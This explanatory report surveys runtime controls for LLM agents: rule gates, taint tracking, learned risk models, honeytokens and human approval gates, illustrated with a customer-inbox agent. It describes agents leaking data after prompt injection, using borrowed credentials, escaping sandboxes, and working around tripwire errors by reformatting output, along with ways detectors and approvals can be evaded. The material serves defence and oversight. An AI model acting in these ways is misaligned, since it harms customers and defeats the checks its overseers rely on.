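| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 0% |

Perfect compliance was expected from the proof, so the increase in completed tasks is more informative. Part of that increase comes from the scoring, which counted a task as complete only if the agent had followed the policy. Still, the result differs from that of the study mentioned earlier, in which agents kept finding new unsafe routes after a block. Agent-C's rules covered the shop's whole policy, which probably left fewer such routes.

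Agent-C did not perform best in every comparison. With Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, it completed 35.8% within policy, while AgentSpec completed 38.7%. Ordinary tasks also took longer with Agent-C, averaging 480 seconds compared with 333 seconds with no control.

In one adversarial shop task, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, against its instructions. With Agent-C in place, the model refused and passed the case to a person. The two closed models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow written policies more reliably.

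*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a simpler rule format. Each rule has a trigger that names an event, such as a bank transfer, and one or more predicates that test the situation, such as whether the recipient is outside the user's family. If every predicate is true, the system carries out the rule's response, in this case asking the user.

AgentSpec has no built-in equivalent of Before, but its predicates can receive the user's request and the trace, so a developer can write code that checks history. One rule stops a household robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of objects that can safely get wet. In a typical dangerous run, the robot fills a mug, picks it up, finds a laptop and pours. The rule blocks that pour but allows the robot to pour onto a houseplant.

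In simulated household tasks, AgentSpec prevented every hazardous action, but completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. It also intercepted more than 90% of risky programs written by a coding agent. The team inspected the 333 programs the rules had flagged and judged 58 harmless. They had written the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the test set, so the results are weaker evidence of how well AgentSpec handles dangers nobody has described.

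Writing rules takes work, and both teams tried having a model do some of it. OpenAI's o1 wrote AgentSpec rules that caught 87.3% of risky programs, but one of its household rules banned all pouring, which would also prevent watering houseplants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's written policy into Agent-C rules that performed as well as the handwritten ones in tests with a smaller model.

### Rules about where data came from

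An order rule blocks an email because the agent read a private record earlier, even if the email only gives the firm's opening hours. Taint tracking tries to establish whether the email contains anything from the record. *Silent Egress* (2026), a paper about data leaks through agents, outlines how this could work. Applied to the inbox, there would be three stages:

1. **Attach.** The harness labels each tool result with its origin. It might mark an email "untrusted" and a customer record "private, customer 4417".
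2. **Spread.** When the agent writes a new tool call, any argument that labelled text has influenced inherits the label.
3. **Check.** Before data reaches a sensitive destination, or sink, the gate compares its labels with the policy. An email's recipient and body are both sinks, and so is the credential field of a refund tool.

The second complaint in a shared session would no longer cause a false alarm, because the reply would carry only the second customer's label. Taint could also stop the agent from using the administrator's key. The harness would label the key as a secret found in the mailbox, and the gate would refuse to accept it as a credential.

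Some labelled data has to reach a sink for the agent to be useful. For instance, to issue a refund, the agent needs the payment number from the customer's email. The firm can allow this by removing the label once the data passes a check, such as confirming that the number belongs to a real payment by the sender.

In an ordinary program, software can follow a value from one instruction to the next, but a language model reads its whole prompt at once, and any part of it may affect any word of the output. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, identify three ways taint can spread that simple copying rules miss. The model can reword the data, so that a customer's payment history becomes "she often pays late". Untrusted text can influence a decision without any of its words appearing in the tool call, as when an email leads the agent to look up a particular person. The agent can also save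 a note to memory and use it in a later session, after the taint label has disappeared.

A cautious designer can label as tainted everything the model writes after it has read tainted text. This covers every possible influence but brings back the false alarms of the state machine. A more selective tracker blocks fewer actions but can miss some influences. CaMeL, which has a separate planner and interpreter, avoids part of this problem because ordinary software passes the data between tools and can track labels exactly.

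Cai and Wen built a selective tracker, NeuroTaint, and tested it on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. It detected flows from sources to sinks substantially better than a baseline modelled on Microsoft's FIDES. However, NeuroTaint works offline, so it can help an investigator understand a leak but not prevent it.

### Learning from past runs

Order and taint rules both require someone to describe the danger in advance. Security researchers have long tried to learn normal behaviour from examples instead. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) did this with system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system.

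Their method slides a short window along a trace of normal calls. For each call, it records which calls appear one place later, two places later and so on. The monitor then counts the pairs in a new trace that are missing from this record. In their example, changing one call in a trace of eight produced 4 mismatches out of a possible 18.

Forrest and colleagues traced more than 1.5 million system calls made by the mail program sendmail as it handled 112 varied messages. A record of about 1,500 entries was enough to describe its normal behaviour. Other common programs differed clearly from this record, and the method detected several known intrusions. In a follow-up, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji also collected normal behaviour from a live environment and found that short sequences separated normal from abnormal runs well. Later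 critics objected that the approach raised too many false alarms and that attackers could imitate normal sequences.

Forrest and colleagues kept their record small by ignoring the arguments of each call. This is another weakness in the inbox example, where the leak and an honest reply use the same tools in the same order. A monitor that recorded only tool names could not tell them apart. An LLM agent's work is also likely to vary more than a mail program's, which makes "normal" harder to define.

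*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2026) uses past runs to predict danger. A domain expert first defines unsafe states and chooses yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household robot, the facts might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is one abstract state. ProbGuard counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another and turns the counts into probabilities. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on in the next step 31 times, a probability of about 17%. ProbGuard also adds a small count to each possible move, so a move missing from the records does not get a probability of zero.

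While the agent works, ProbGuard calculates the chance that it will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold. Suppose test runs of the inbox agent show that, after it reads an outsider's message, it looks up more than 20 customers in 10% of runs and finishes safely in the rest. Suppose also that 40% of the runs with many lookups end in a leak. The chance of staying safe is then

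- 0.6 after the lookups
- 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.6) = 0.96 before them.

With a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard would let the agent read the message but would intervene after the lookups, before the agent had proposed any email. The order rule would act only when the agent proposed the email.

Wang and Wei tested two responses on simulated household tasks. One stops the run, and the other adds a warning to the agent's prompt so it can change its plan:

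| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

A strict threshold kept the agent safe mainly by preventing it from finishing. With the warning, the agent did far more useful work, though about one run in seven was still unsafe. In tests on a driving system that did not use a language model, ProbGuard predicted violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, with no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3. At 0.5, its false positive rate on safe drives was 75%.

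These predictions assume that the current abstract state contains everything relevant to what happens next. If the agent's behaviour also depends on an instruction it read ten calls ago, and none of the chosen facts records that, the estimate can be wrong. Wang and Wei also learned each model from only 30 traces, although their formal guarantee of accuracy would have required between 530 and about 100,000 for the household tasks. The inbox team would also find few leaks to learn from in ordinary logs, and simulated attacks may not resemble the next real one.

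### What stopping a run can enforce

Schneider's paper sets a limit on any gate whose only power is to watch a run and stop it. Such a gate can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

- It judges each run separately, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing the agent does later can repair it.
- Every violation becomes visible after a finite number of steps.

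Computer scientists call such policies safety properties, which roughly require that nothing bad ever happens. Basin (2012) notes that history-based access rules belong to this class. The inbox rule does too, because the forbidden email is a definite event that the gate can stop.

The requirement that an agent eventually answer every complaint is not a safety property. The agent might still reply no matter how long a customer has waited, so the gate can never establish a violation. Agent-C's After rules have this problem. Agent-C can prevent a run from counting as safely finished while a required step is missing, but this does not ensure that the agent will take the step.

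A gate cannot enforce even some safety properties. An agent violates "the agent answers within an hour" at a clear moment, when the hour ends without an answer, but stopping the agent does not prevent that violation.

The result also explains why taint rules block harmless actions or miss leaks. Information has flowed from a record to an email if a different record would have led to a different email. Checking this requires comparing the actual run with runs that never took place, so a halting monitor cannot enforce exactly "no private information leaves". It can enforce a stricter rule, such as "no email leaves after a private read", but that rule also blocks some harmless emails.

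Schneider's result concerns monitors that can only halt a program. Later work showed that monitors can enforce more policies if they can also insert or suppress actions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies halting monitors to agents, with separate verdicts on the agent and its environment. Separate verdicts would help the firm tell whether an agent broke a rule or a payment system returned something unexpected.

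Even a sound policy needs complete information. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that the rule has to cover them all. In the inbox example, a calendar invitation or a shared file could carry data out as easily as an email. Prempti has a similar gap because it checks the command that starts a program but not what the program then does. The agent must also be unable to alter the gate's record of its state. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues found few reports of tamper-protected records.

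Separate gates are easy to combine. An action has to satisfy the rules of every gate, so the firm can write and test a rule about refunds without rewriting the one about email. However, each new gate can block more legitimate actions.

### Responses to a match

When a proposed call matches a rule, the simplest response is to block it. The gate can end the run or return a refusal that lets the agent try something else. Ending the run makes sense after a clear sign of an attack, since whatever misled the agent is still in its prompt. If the agent skipped a payment lookup, a refusal that names the missing step is usually more useful.

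The gate can also refer the call to a person for approval, as AgentSpec does for a transfer outside the family. This helps when the customer wants her accountant copied in, because the trace cannot show whether her request is reasonable.

Another option is to substitute a safer action. AgentSpec can run a predefined action or have a model reconsider the plan, and an inbox gate could save a blocked reply as a draft. The replacement needs checking too, because a draft in a folder that outsiders can open would still leak the data.

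Finally, the gate can log the match and let the call proceed. This prevents nothing, but it lets the firm measure false alarms before it turns on blocking. CNCF recommends running Prempti this way for a few sessions to see what the agent touches and adjust the rules.

NEXUS chooses among four responses based on how serious the match is. It blocks a plan with two critical violations. If there is only one, it uses a statistical risk score to decide whether to block the plan or ask the user. Lesser problems lead to a request for confirmation or a revised plan. On 128 synthetic cases, NEXUS chose the correct response 64% of the time, compared with 37% for a version that used only rules. The two versions were equally good at separating safe plans from unsafe ones, so the risk score helped only with the choice of response.

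## The case for planting decoys

Sequence gates depend on someone describing dangerous or normal sequences of actions in advance. A decoy, such as a fake customer record or an unused password, takes less foresight because any contact with it is suspicious. Staff don't need to know what hidden instruction, if any, led the agent to it.

The research institute FDD (2021) illustrates the advantage of decoys with two user accounts. When an alert reports unusual activity on the account of Smith, an employee, the defenders have to decide whether to investigate, and then whether the activity shows a breach. The second account is a decoy in the name of Jones. Nobody called Jones works there, so any activity on the account indicates a breach and the defenders can respond immediately.

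Decoys also avoid a weakness of detectors that look for suspicious wording. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested a detector that compares text with known attack phrases and allows for synonyms. It caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none after an attacker who knew how it scored synonyms reworded the attacks. An alarm on a fake password goes off when the agent tries to get the password, however the attacker words the email.

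### Honeypots, honeytokens and honeywords

*SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) dates honeypots to at least the 1980s. A honeypot can keep attackers busy or let defenders study their methods. Some honeypots, known as canaries, exist mainly to reveal a break-in sooner.

Lance Spitzner's honeytoken, which *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) dates to 2003, used a piece of data as the decoy instead of a computer. A fake access key, for example, costs almost nothing to make, and a firm can leave one in places where it would never run a fake server.

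Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest applied the idea to password files in 2013. In their scheme, a website stores several false passwords, or honeywords, alongside each user's real one. A thief who steals and cracks the file cannot tell which password is real. A separate server records which one is real and raises an alarm when someone logs in with a honeyword. The honeywords must not look too much like the real password, or a user's typing error could set off the alarm.

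### Watching one's own agent

A firm can plant decoys to find out when its own agent has strayed or an attacker has hijacked it. The firm can also plant them to catch outside attackers, some of whom now use agents themselves. The two uses share much of their technology.

The first is the one that matters for the accounts inbox. In *Honeypots for AI Agents*, obormot points out that agents often have broad access to credentials, configuration files and command histories, and suggests borrowing the honeypot from network security to catch an agent that reads what it shouldn't. The firm has advantages here that it lacks against an outsider, because it knows the agent's task, writes its tool list, keeps its trace and can stop the run. But an honest agent working nearby all day might touch the decoy by accident, a problem that public honeypots mostly avoid.

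Against outsiders, defenders usually want a tempting decoy, and they may want to do more than raise an alarm. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* describes 15 techniques for hindering attackers' agents, including one that tricks an agent into running untrusted code. In tests, the techniques protected all 11 practice hacking targets. The tests don't show whether a hijacked office agent would touch a fake customer record, and a firm would hardly want to use techniques that sabotage its own agent.

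Some findings about outside attackers also apply to LLM agents. hrbrmstr (2026), *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, reports that an unknown operator stole 53 planted cloud credentials over six days and tried to use each one within ten seconds of stealing it. If a real key had been next to a fake one, the thief could have used it long before anyone read the alert. The response to an alert therefore has to be at least partly automatic.

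Decoys can also be easy to recognise. Bridges and colleagues cite a search that used 20 signatures of default responses to find more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet. Gans models an intruder who can check whether a key is a decoy before using it. The defender wants the intruder to be just willing to try the key, but an intruder with that much doubt also gains the most from checking. In some cases, easier checks lead to fewer alarms without reducing attacks on genuine resources, so a month without alarms is weak evidence that nobody has attacked. The model concerns a deliberate intruder, though, and an overeager agent trying to finish a refund has less reason to suspect a trap.

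Both uses of decoys can apply to the same agent. Gans mentions a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data, that began with an evaluation of an automated agent. For Hugging Face, the evaluators' stray agent was an outside intruder.

### Decoy tools

Munirathinam's open-source package, prompt-shield, puts the decoy in the agent's tool list:

1. The operator adds tools with names such as `admin_shell` and `system_key_dump`. They do nothing.
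2. The model reads the list and chooses among the real and fake tools as it works.
3. When the agent requests a call, prompt-shield compares the tool's name with the list of decoys.
4. A match raises an alarm with a confidence of 1.0, the maximum. The harness can then refuse the call and end the run.

A second mode scans incoming text and raises an alarm with a confidence of 0.95 if the text mentions a decoy's name. This could catch a hidden instruction before the agent acts on it.

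Munirathinam argues from the design that decoy calls give 100% precision, meaning that every alarm is a true one, because no harmless request leads to these tools. Twenty unit tests show that the detector recognises decoy calls in several formats, but Munirathinam has not yet run it on a benchmark, and nobody has measured how often an honest agent calls a decoy.

An agent probably does sometimes call a decoy tool without any attacker being involved, because a tool's presence on the list suggests that the agent may use it. If a refund fails with a permission error, for example, the inbox agent might try `admin_shell`. The firm would want to know about that, but it would be wrong to follow Munirathinam's proposal and treat the call as a confirmed prompt injection. The text scan is even more likely to raise a false alarm, since a software supplier could mention an "admin_shell" in an ordinary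 email.

Operators should replace the default names, because anyone can read them in the published code. Zeltser, who describes a fake tool server for catching intruders, recommends names that sound like real internal services, such as `secrets_vault_read`. When a firm is watching its own agent, however, a convincing name may also lead an honest agent to call the tool. A description that reserves the tool for system administrators would make harmless calls less likely, so any call that still came would be more informative.

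Zeltser's fake tools usually reply that access is denied. By then the server has recorded the arguments of the call, which can show what the caller was looking for.

### Planted credentials and records

Zeltser, in *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, advises defenders to put fake credentials among the secrets and configuration files that attackers search. The inbox agent's habit of borrowing keys makes it a good candidate:

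1. Staff create a key that looks like an administrator's key for the payment system but grants no access.
2. They remove the real keys from the mailbox and leave the fake one in an old folder that refund work never requires.
3. A refund fails, and the agent searches the folder, finds the key and tries it.
4. The payment system rejects the key and sends an alert, which also suspends the agent.
5. Staff read the trace to find out whether an email led the agent to the key or the agent went looking for it on its own.

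The alarm goes off when the agent uses the key. If the agent only reads the key or copies it into an email, the payment system raises no alarm. The firm would need a separate alarm on the folder to detect that the agent had read the key.

A planted configuration file works similarly. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and keep a list of tool servers in a file. Thinkst (2026), a company that makes decoys, offers a fake entry that leads to a server it monitors. When an agent connects, the alert gives the agent's network address, the type of request and the name of any tool it called. A note the defender wrote when planting the file identifies where it is. However, newer software may check whether it can trust a server before connecting, and an agent that stops at that check won't trigger the alert.

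Decoy records work well in the customer database. The firm invents a customer, leaves that customer out of every mailing and report, and sets the database to send an alert when anyone reads the entry. The inbox agent normally finds customers by the sender's address, so a genuine complaint should never lead it to retrieve the fake record. An agent copying the whole list to a stranger would read it. The alert can arrive while the agent is still collecting records, in time for the harness to hold the outgoing email.

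A fake customer record can also include a working email address. If a stranger writes to that address, it suggests that the customer list has leaked, even if the firm didn't notice the leak when it happened. By then the firm can only warn its customers.

### Strings that stop a model request

Tool results go back to the model, so the firm can stop a run when a known string appears in one. Anthropic's August product announcement, *Inference hooks* (2026), introduced the checkpoint this requires, mainly to keep confidential data from reaching the model. In December, Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) described how companies could use that checkpoint to stop agents that exceed their scope or escape their sandboxes.

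The firm runs a security server that holds a list of refusal strings. Anthropic's *Inference hooks*, the feature's documentation, describes the exchange between that server and Anthropic's. With a honeytoken, it would go as follows:

1. Staff plant a random string outside the agent's permitted area and add it to the list.
2. The agent strays and opens the file. Its harness adds the file's text to the conversation.
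3. Before the model runs again, Anthropic sends the conversation to the firm's server, with a signature that proves where the request came from.
4. The server finds the string and replies "deny". By default, it has five seconds to answer.
5. Anthropic rejects the request, shows the user a message and records the denial. The model never receives the text.

A single match can stop the whole run. Each new request includes the earlier conversation, so the string appears again and the server denies that request too. Work can resume only when a user removes the string or starts a new conversation. By contrast, a fake credential that triggers an alarm when used would let the agent read the file and continue working. The firm can combine the two by adding the fake key to the list of refusal strings.

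*Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists places where Anthropic suggests putting the strings, including folders outside the part of the file system that the sandbox shares, the names of servers where agents should never run, and network services outside the agent's assignment. Anthropic also suggests the store of passwords and keys in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. If each place has its own string, staff can also see from the alert where the agent has been.

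Anthropic recommends that decoy strings include at least eight random characters. Using upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits, there are 62⁸, or about 218 trillion, possible eight-character strings. There are only about 15 million four-character strings, so in random text a given one would appear by chance roughly once every 15 million characters, and a busy company could send that much text in a day. The string should still be fairly short, because many tools cut off long results and might cut the string in half.

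Some agents hand parts of a task to subagents, each with its own conversation. If a subagent reads the string, its request fails, but the parent agent keeps running and may try again. Anthropic warns that models may try to get around the error, for instance by changing the form of the output. Its reference software therefore repeats the string in the error message, so the server also blocks the parent if its next prompt includes that message.

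If a decoy string leaks, an attacker can use it to interrupt the service. For example, a stranger could email the string to an inbox the agent reads, which would halt the agent as soon as it opened the message. The damage is limited to one organisation because each organisation's strings apply only to its own traffic. Staff can restore service by planting a new string and taking the old one off the list. They also need to check where in the conversation the match appeared, because a match in an incoming email is evidence of a leak rather than a misbehaving agent.

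The hook inspects text but not images, so it would miss a string in a screenshot. If the firm's server fails, Anthropic either blocks every request or lets them all through without inspection, depending on the firm's settings. The hook is available only to Claude Enterprise customers, not to companies that build agents directly on Anthropic's developer platform. A firm with its own harness could run a similar scan there, since the harness assembles each prompt.

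According to Pogorelec, a replay of recorded sandbox escapes showed that honeytokens would have interrupted 93% of them. How often agents touch decoys in other settings and how much to trust the alarm when they do are separate questions.

### How placement affects the value of an alarm

Suppose the inbox agent completes 10,000 runs, and attackers compromise 10 of them. In 60% of the compromised runs, the agent touches a decoy, which gives six true alarms. The number of false alarms depends on how many of the 9,990 harmless runs also touch one:

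| Harmless runs that touch a decoy | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | about 100 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 6 | about 10 | 38% |
| 0.01% | 6 | about 1 | 86% |

If 0.1% of harmless runs trigger the decoy, about 6 of 16 alarms are real. At 0.01%, about 6 of 7 are real, which could justify suspending the agent automatically. Making the decoy more tempting helps much less than reducing false alarms, because harmless runs greatly outnumber compromised ones.

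The false alarm rate depends on where the decoy is placed. Suppose the decoy is a fake customer record. If one run in 1,000 involves a report that reads every customer's record, each of those runs will raise a false alarm, which is the middle row of the table. Leaving the fake customer out of the report removes those alarms without making the decoy any less useful against a thief. Similarly, a fake key will raise more false alarms in a folder that the agent searches for old invoices than in one it has no reason to open.

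Adding more decoys gives both compromised and honest agents more chances to touch one. If ten decoys each attract 0.01% of harmless runs, and no run touches two, then 0.1% of harmless runs will touch a decoy. That would put the firm back in the middle row unless the extra decoys also caught more attacks.

It takes many runs to show that the false-alarm rate is very low. After 1,000 harmless test runs in which no decoy is touched, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, only about one alarm in six would be real. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take roughly 30,000 such runs. The firm could collect these from live work by running the hook in shadow mode, which records verdicts without blocking anything.

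### Official guidance

In September 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance on deploying decoys, its first according to *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026). The agency is concerned about intruders who look much like staff because they use legitimate credentials and ordinary administrative tools. A hijacked agent is similarly hard to spot because it works with access that the firm has given it.

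CISA's definition of a decoy, as gHale (2026), in *Learning Cyber Decoy Strategies*, reports it, covers systems, accounts and data that appear legitimate but serve to distract adversaries, reveal them or gather intelligence about them. Zorz (2026), in *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using*, decoys, sets out the agency's four tests for a good tripwire. Applied to the fake administrator's key, they would mean:

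- It reflects a known threat. The inbox agent has borrowed a key before.
- Contact with it is distinct from normal behaviour. No refund requires the folder or the key.
- Existing monitoring can detect the contact. The payment system already logs failed attempts to sign in.
- The firm has a clear response. An alert suspends the agent, and a named person reads the trace.

CISA tells organisations to start with the security tools they already own. It recommends putting decoys where existing detection is weakest, then testing them with simulated attacks. It treats luring intruders into a controlled environment for study as a later step, because that requires isolated systems and skilled staff. It also warns that attackers must not be able to use a decoy to reach real systems, so the fake key must not grant any access.

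In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, Zeltser (2026) cites trials in which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found a "compelling case" for using more deception. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, calls honeypots a promising and underused measure for securing a company's own agents.

Zeltser supports decoys but doubts they will become standard. None of the major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies that Zeltser has seen requires them, and earlier waves of interest faded because busy teams had more urgent work. Someone has to remember where each decoy is, keep it believable and make sure new reports and backups don't set it off. Zeltser quotes an analyst's 2021 warning that decoys won't help an organisation that is bad at the basics. For the inbox, that means removing the administrator's real key before planting a fake one.

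### Harm that touches no decoy

In the example of 10,000 runs, four of the ten compromised runs raise no alarm because the agent never touches a decoy. An attacker who asks for one named customer's record gets it without the agent reading the fake customer's entry. Data can also pass from one system to another without appearing in the model's prompt, in which case a refusal string has no effect.

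More decoys would catch some of these runs, but much of the possible harm involves tools and files the agent has to use for its task. If a clerk tells the agent to refund a friend, it makes a real payment with the ordinary refund tool. When the agent deletes the wrong files, it destroys real invoices in the folder staff told it to tidy.

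## The case for asking a person first

An approval gate can stop some harm that no decoy would reveal. When the inbox agent proposes to delete a batch of invoices, the harness can pause and show the list to someone in accounts, who may know that the batch holds the only copies. The agent may have no way to find this out on its own.

### What a person can add

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that agent security depends mainly on whether an action matches what the user intended. Requests are rarely precise enough to show this. A user who asks an agent to "tidy up the invoices" hasn't said whether to keep last year's scans, and a better model cannot recover information the user never gave. They cite a study of agents with incomplete instructions, in which being able to ask for clarification raised task success by up to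 74%.

The argument depends on the approver having the missing information. The clerk who asked for the tidying may know which scans matter, but a manager who covers approvals on Fridays may not.

Approval is most valuable before an action that nobody can undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) sorts actions by how easily they can be reversed and how much damage they could do. A draft reply is harmless and easy to discard, but a company cannot get back a customer list that its agent has emailed to a stranger.

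A firm also needs someone to answer for what the agent does. If an auditor asks who authorised a refund, a log entry that reads "Alice approved" is of limited help because, as *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out, it doesn't identify what she approved or which version of the policy applied. The approver should be independent of the request. If a clerk tells the agent to refund a friend, somebody else has to approve the payment.

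### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

EU law will require human oversight of some AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the amended text of that part of the AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
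- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each action. The closest rule covers remote biometric identification, where an organisation may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

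Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Annex I of the Act covers some that are parts of regulated products, and Annex III covers uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The accounts inbox probably falls outside all of them, but an agent that screened job applicants would probably fall inside. Adding an approval gate would not change either classification. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines treat a system's intended purpose as decisive, whether or not a person is involved.

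As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The amendment that postponed the deadlines took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards the Commission had requested for high-risk systems.

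### From pause to resumption

Suppose the agent finds that the firm charged a customer £38 twice. An approval gate would handle the refund like this:

1. The agent proposes the refund, and the harness checks the call against the firm's rules. In Huang and Zhou's version, some rules block dangerous actions outright and others allow low-risk ones. Everything else goes to a person.
2. The harness saves the conversation so far, the proposed call and an identifier for that call. The run can now wait for minutes or days without losing its place.
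3. A member of staff receives a request that describes the action.
4. They allow it, refuse it, edit the amount before allowing it, or tell the harness to always allow calls of this kind.
5. The harness reloads the saved run. After an approval, it makes the call and adds the result to the prompt. After a refusal, it adds the refusal instead, and the agent can try something else or finish.

Staff can attach a reason to a refusal, such as "we refunded this by phone". They can also edit a wrong amount without starting the task again. "Always allow" saves time by turning one answer into a standing permission, but staff may not consider everything it covers. If it covers all refunds, choosing it for a £38 refund could let the agent issue a £2,000 one without asking.

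In *SemaClaw*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) build the pause into the software that runs the agent instead of adding it to individual tools. They argue that checking each tool separately isn't enough because an agent's sequence of actions is too unpredictable. Their design also lets the agent start the conversation, so the inbox agent could ask which of two payments is the duplicate.

The harness should limit how many approval requests can wait at once. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a comparison of agent frameworks, tested five that have a built-in pause. In each, a single model response could create 20 pending approvals. The paper was able to check seven frameworks for a limit on the number or rate of requests, and none had one.

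### Making an approval cover one exact action

A clerk approves a £38 refund, but the saved request changes to £380 before the run resumes. If the harness recorded only that the clerk approved the third call, and not the amount, the customer gets £380.

Frameworks differ in whether they check that a call's arguments are still the ones a person approved. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, ties an approval to the call's arguments and rejects a resumed run if they have changed. *Approve What, Exactly?* found two other frameworks that run whatever arguments are in the saved state. These results describe the frameworks' built-in features, and developers can add the missing checks.

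Flaws of this kind have reached real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 security flaws, since fixed by the vendors, in which a product went beyond what an approval or policy covered. In 12 of them, the product did more than the approval named, displayed or recorded. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after something it depended on, such as a script or a setting, had changed. The sample cannot show how common such flaws are, because the paper selected cases that fit this description.

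One remedy is to compare the action with the approval at the last possible moment. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) does this for web-browsing agents. It records the recipient and amount that the person approved, then inspects the request as it leaves the browser. If either has changed, it cancels the action and asks the person again. A check made only before the click would miss any change the page made to the payment afterwards.

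An approval should also work only once. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that marks an approval as used before carrying out the action. If the payment system is slow to confirm a refund and the harness tries again, the second attempt fails because the approval has already been used, and the customer doesn't receive two refunds.

An action may also be acceptable when a reviewer checks it but no longer acceptable when the system applies it. *Approved Too Late* (2026) considers this problem with a model as the reviewer. People usually take longer to answer, which leaves more time for things to change. For example, while the inbox agent's request waits overnight, a colleague might refund the same customer by phone. A time limit reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the colleague could make the refund a minute after the approval.

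With all of these checks in place, the harness would issue the refund only if:

- the tool, payment number, recipient and amount match those the person approved
- the approval has not expired
- no earlier attempt has used it
- the payment is still in the state the person saw, with no refund against it.

These checks do little good if the agent can reach the payment system some other way. *Guarded Commits* notes that the person who approved a code change used to hold the credential that carried it out. Now the agent may hold that credential while the person reviews the change on a separate screen, so the change can go through without the review. The paper proposes keeping the credential in a separate program, as McKerchar's sealed tools do, and having that program check the approval record before it acts.

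### Choices in the design of a gate

Human approval is already common in commercial products. Wang, Li and Tian surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use, 59 research papers and 26 security add-ons, covering work up to April 2026. Of the 21 systems, 15 included approval during the run, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, and 14 let users write policies. None had users label data as trusted or untrusted, and none automatically checked each action against the user's original request.

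Wang and colleagues regard this agreement among companies as evidence that human participation is more reliable than the automated alternatives. It is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a company may choose approval prompts for being easy to build. Anthropic's automated reviewer also now makes many of these decisions in Claude Code. The survey is more useful as a map of the options, which the table below applies to the inbox:

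| Design choice | Options in the survey | A reasonable choice for the inbox |
|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | A command or tool call, a batch, a plan, a file change or extra access | Each refund, and each batch of deletions |
| How far one approval extends (granularity) | One call, one plan, a whole session, or an extent that varies with risk | One call for refunds, a session for routine lookups |
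| What triggers the pause | Every action, an attempt to leave the sandbox, high estimated risk, a dangerous pattern or the agent's own doubt | Refunds, deletions and emails with attachments |
| What the person sees | A bare question, the raw command, an explanation of the risk, a comparison of file versions or a summary with details on request | A summary in plain English, with the records behind it |
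| What the person can do | Allow or refuse, have the choice remembered, edit the action or add a comment | Allow once, edit or refuse |

The survey's main finding is that no type of control combined a low burden on the user with a strong guarantee of safety. Approval during the run offered strong protection but demanded the most attention, since a single coding task can trigger dozens of requests. Wang and colleagues based these ratings on their own reading of papers and public documentation, without a user study. The protection from approval also depends on how much attention people give each request.

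Most ways of reducing the number of approval requests have drawbacks. Each click on "always allow" lets the agent do more without asking, and only two of the surveyed systems offered any way to narrow those permissions again. Letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox works well if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. The survey's most promising alternative is RTBAS, a research system that asks only about high-risk actions. In controlled experiments, it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%, but none of the 21 production systems had adopted it. OpenAI's Codex comes close by asking only when the agent needs to leave its sandbox.

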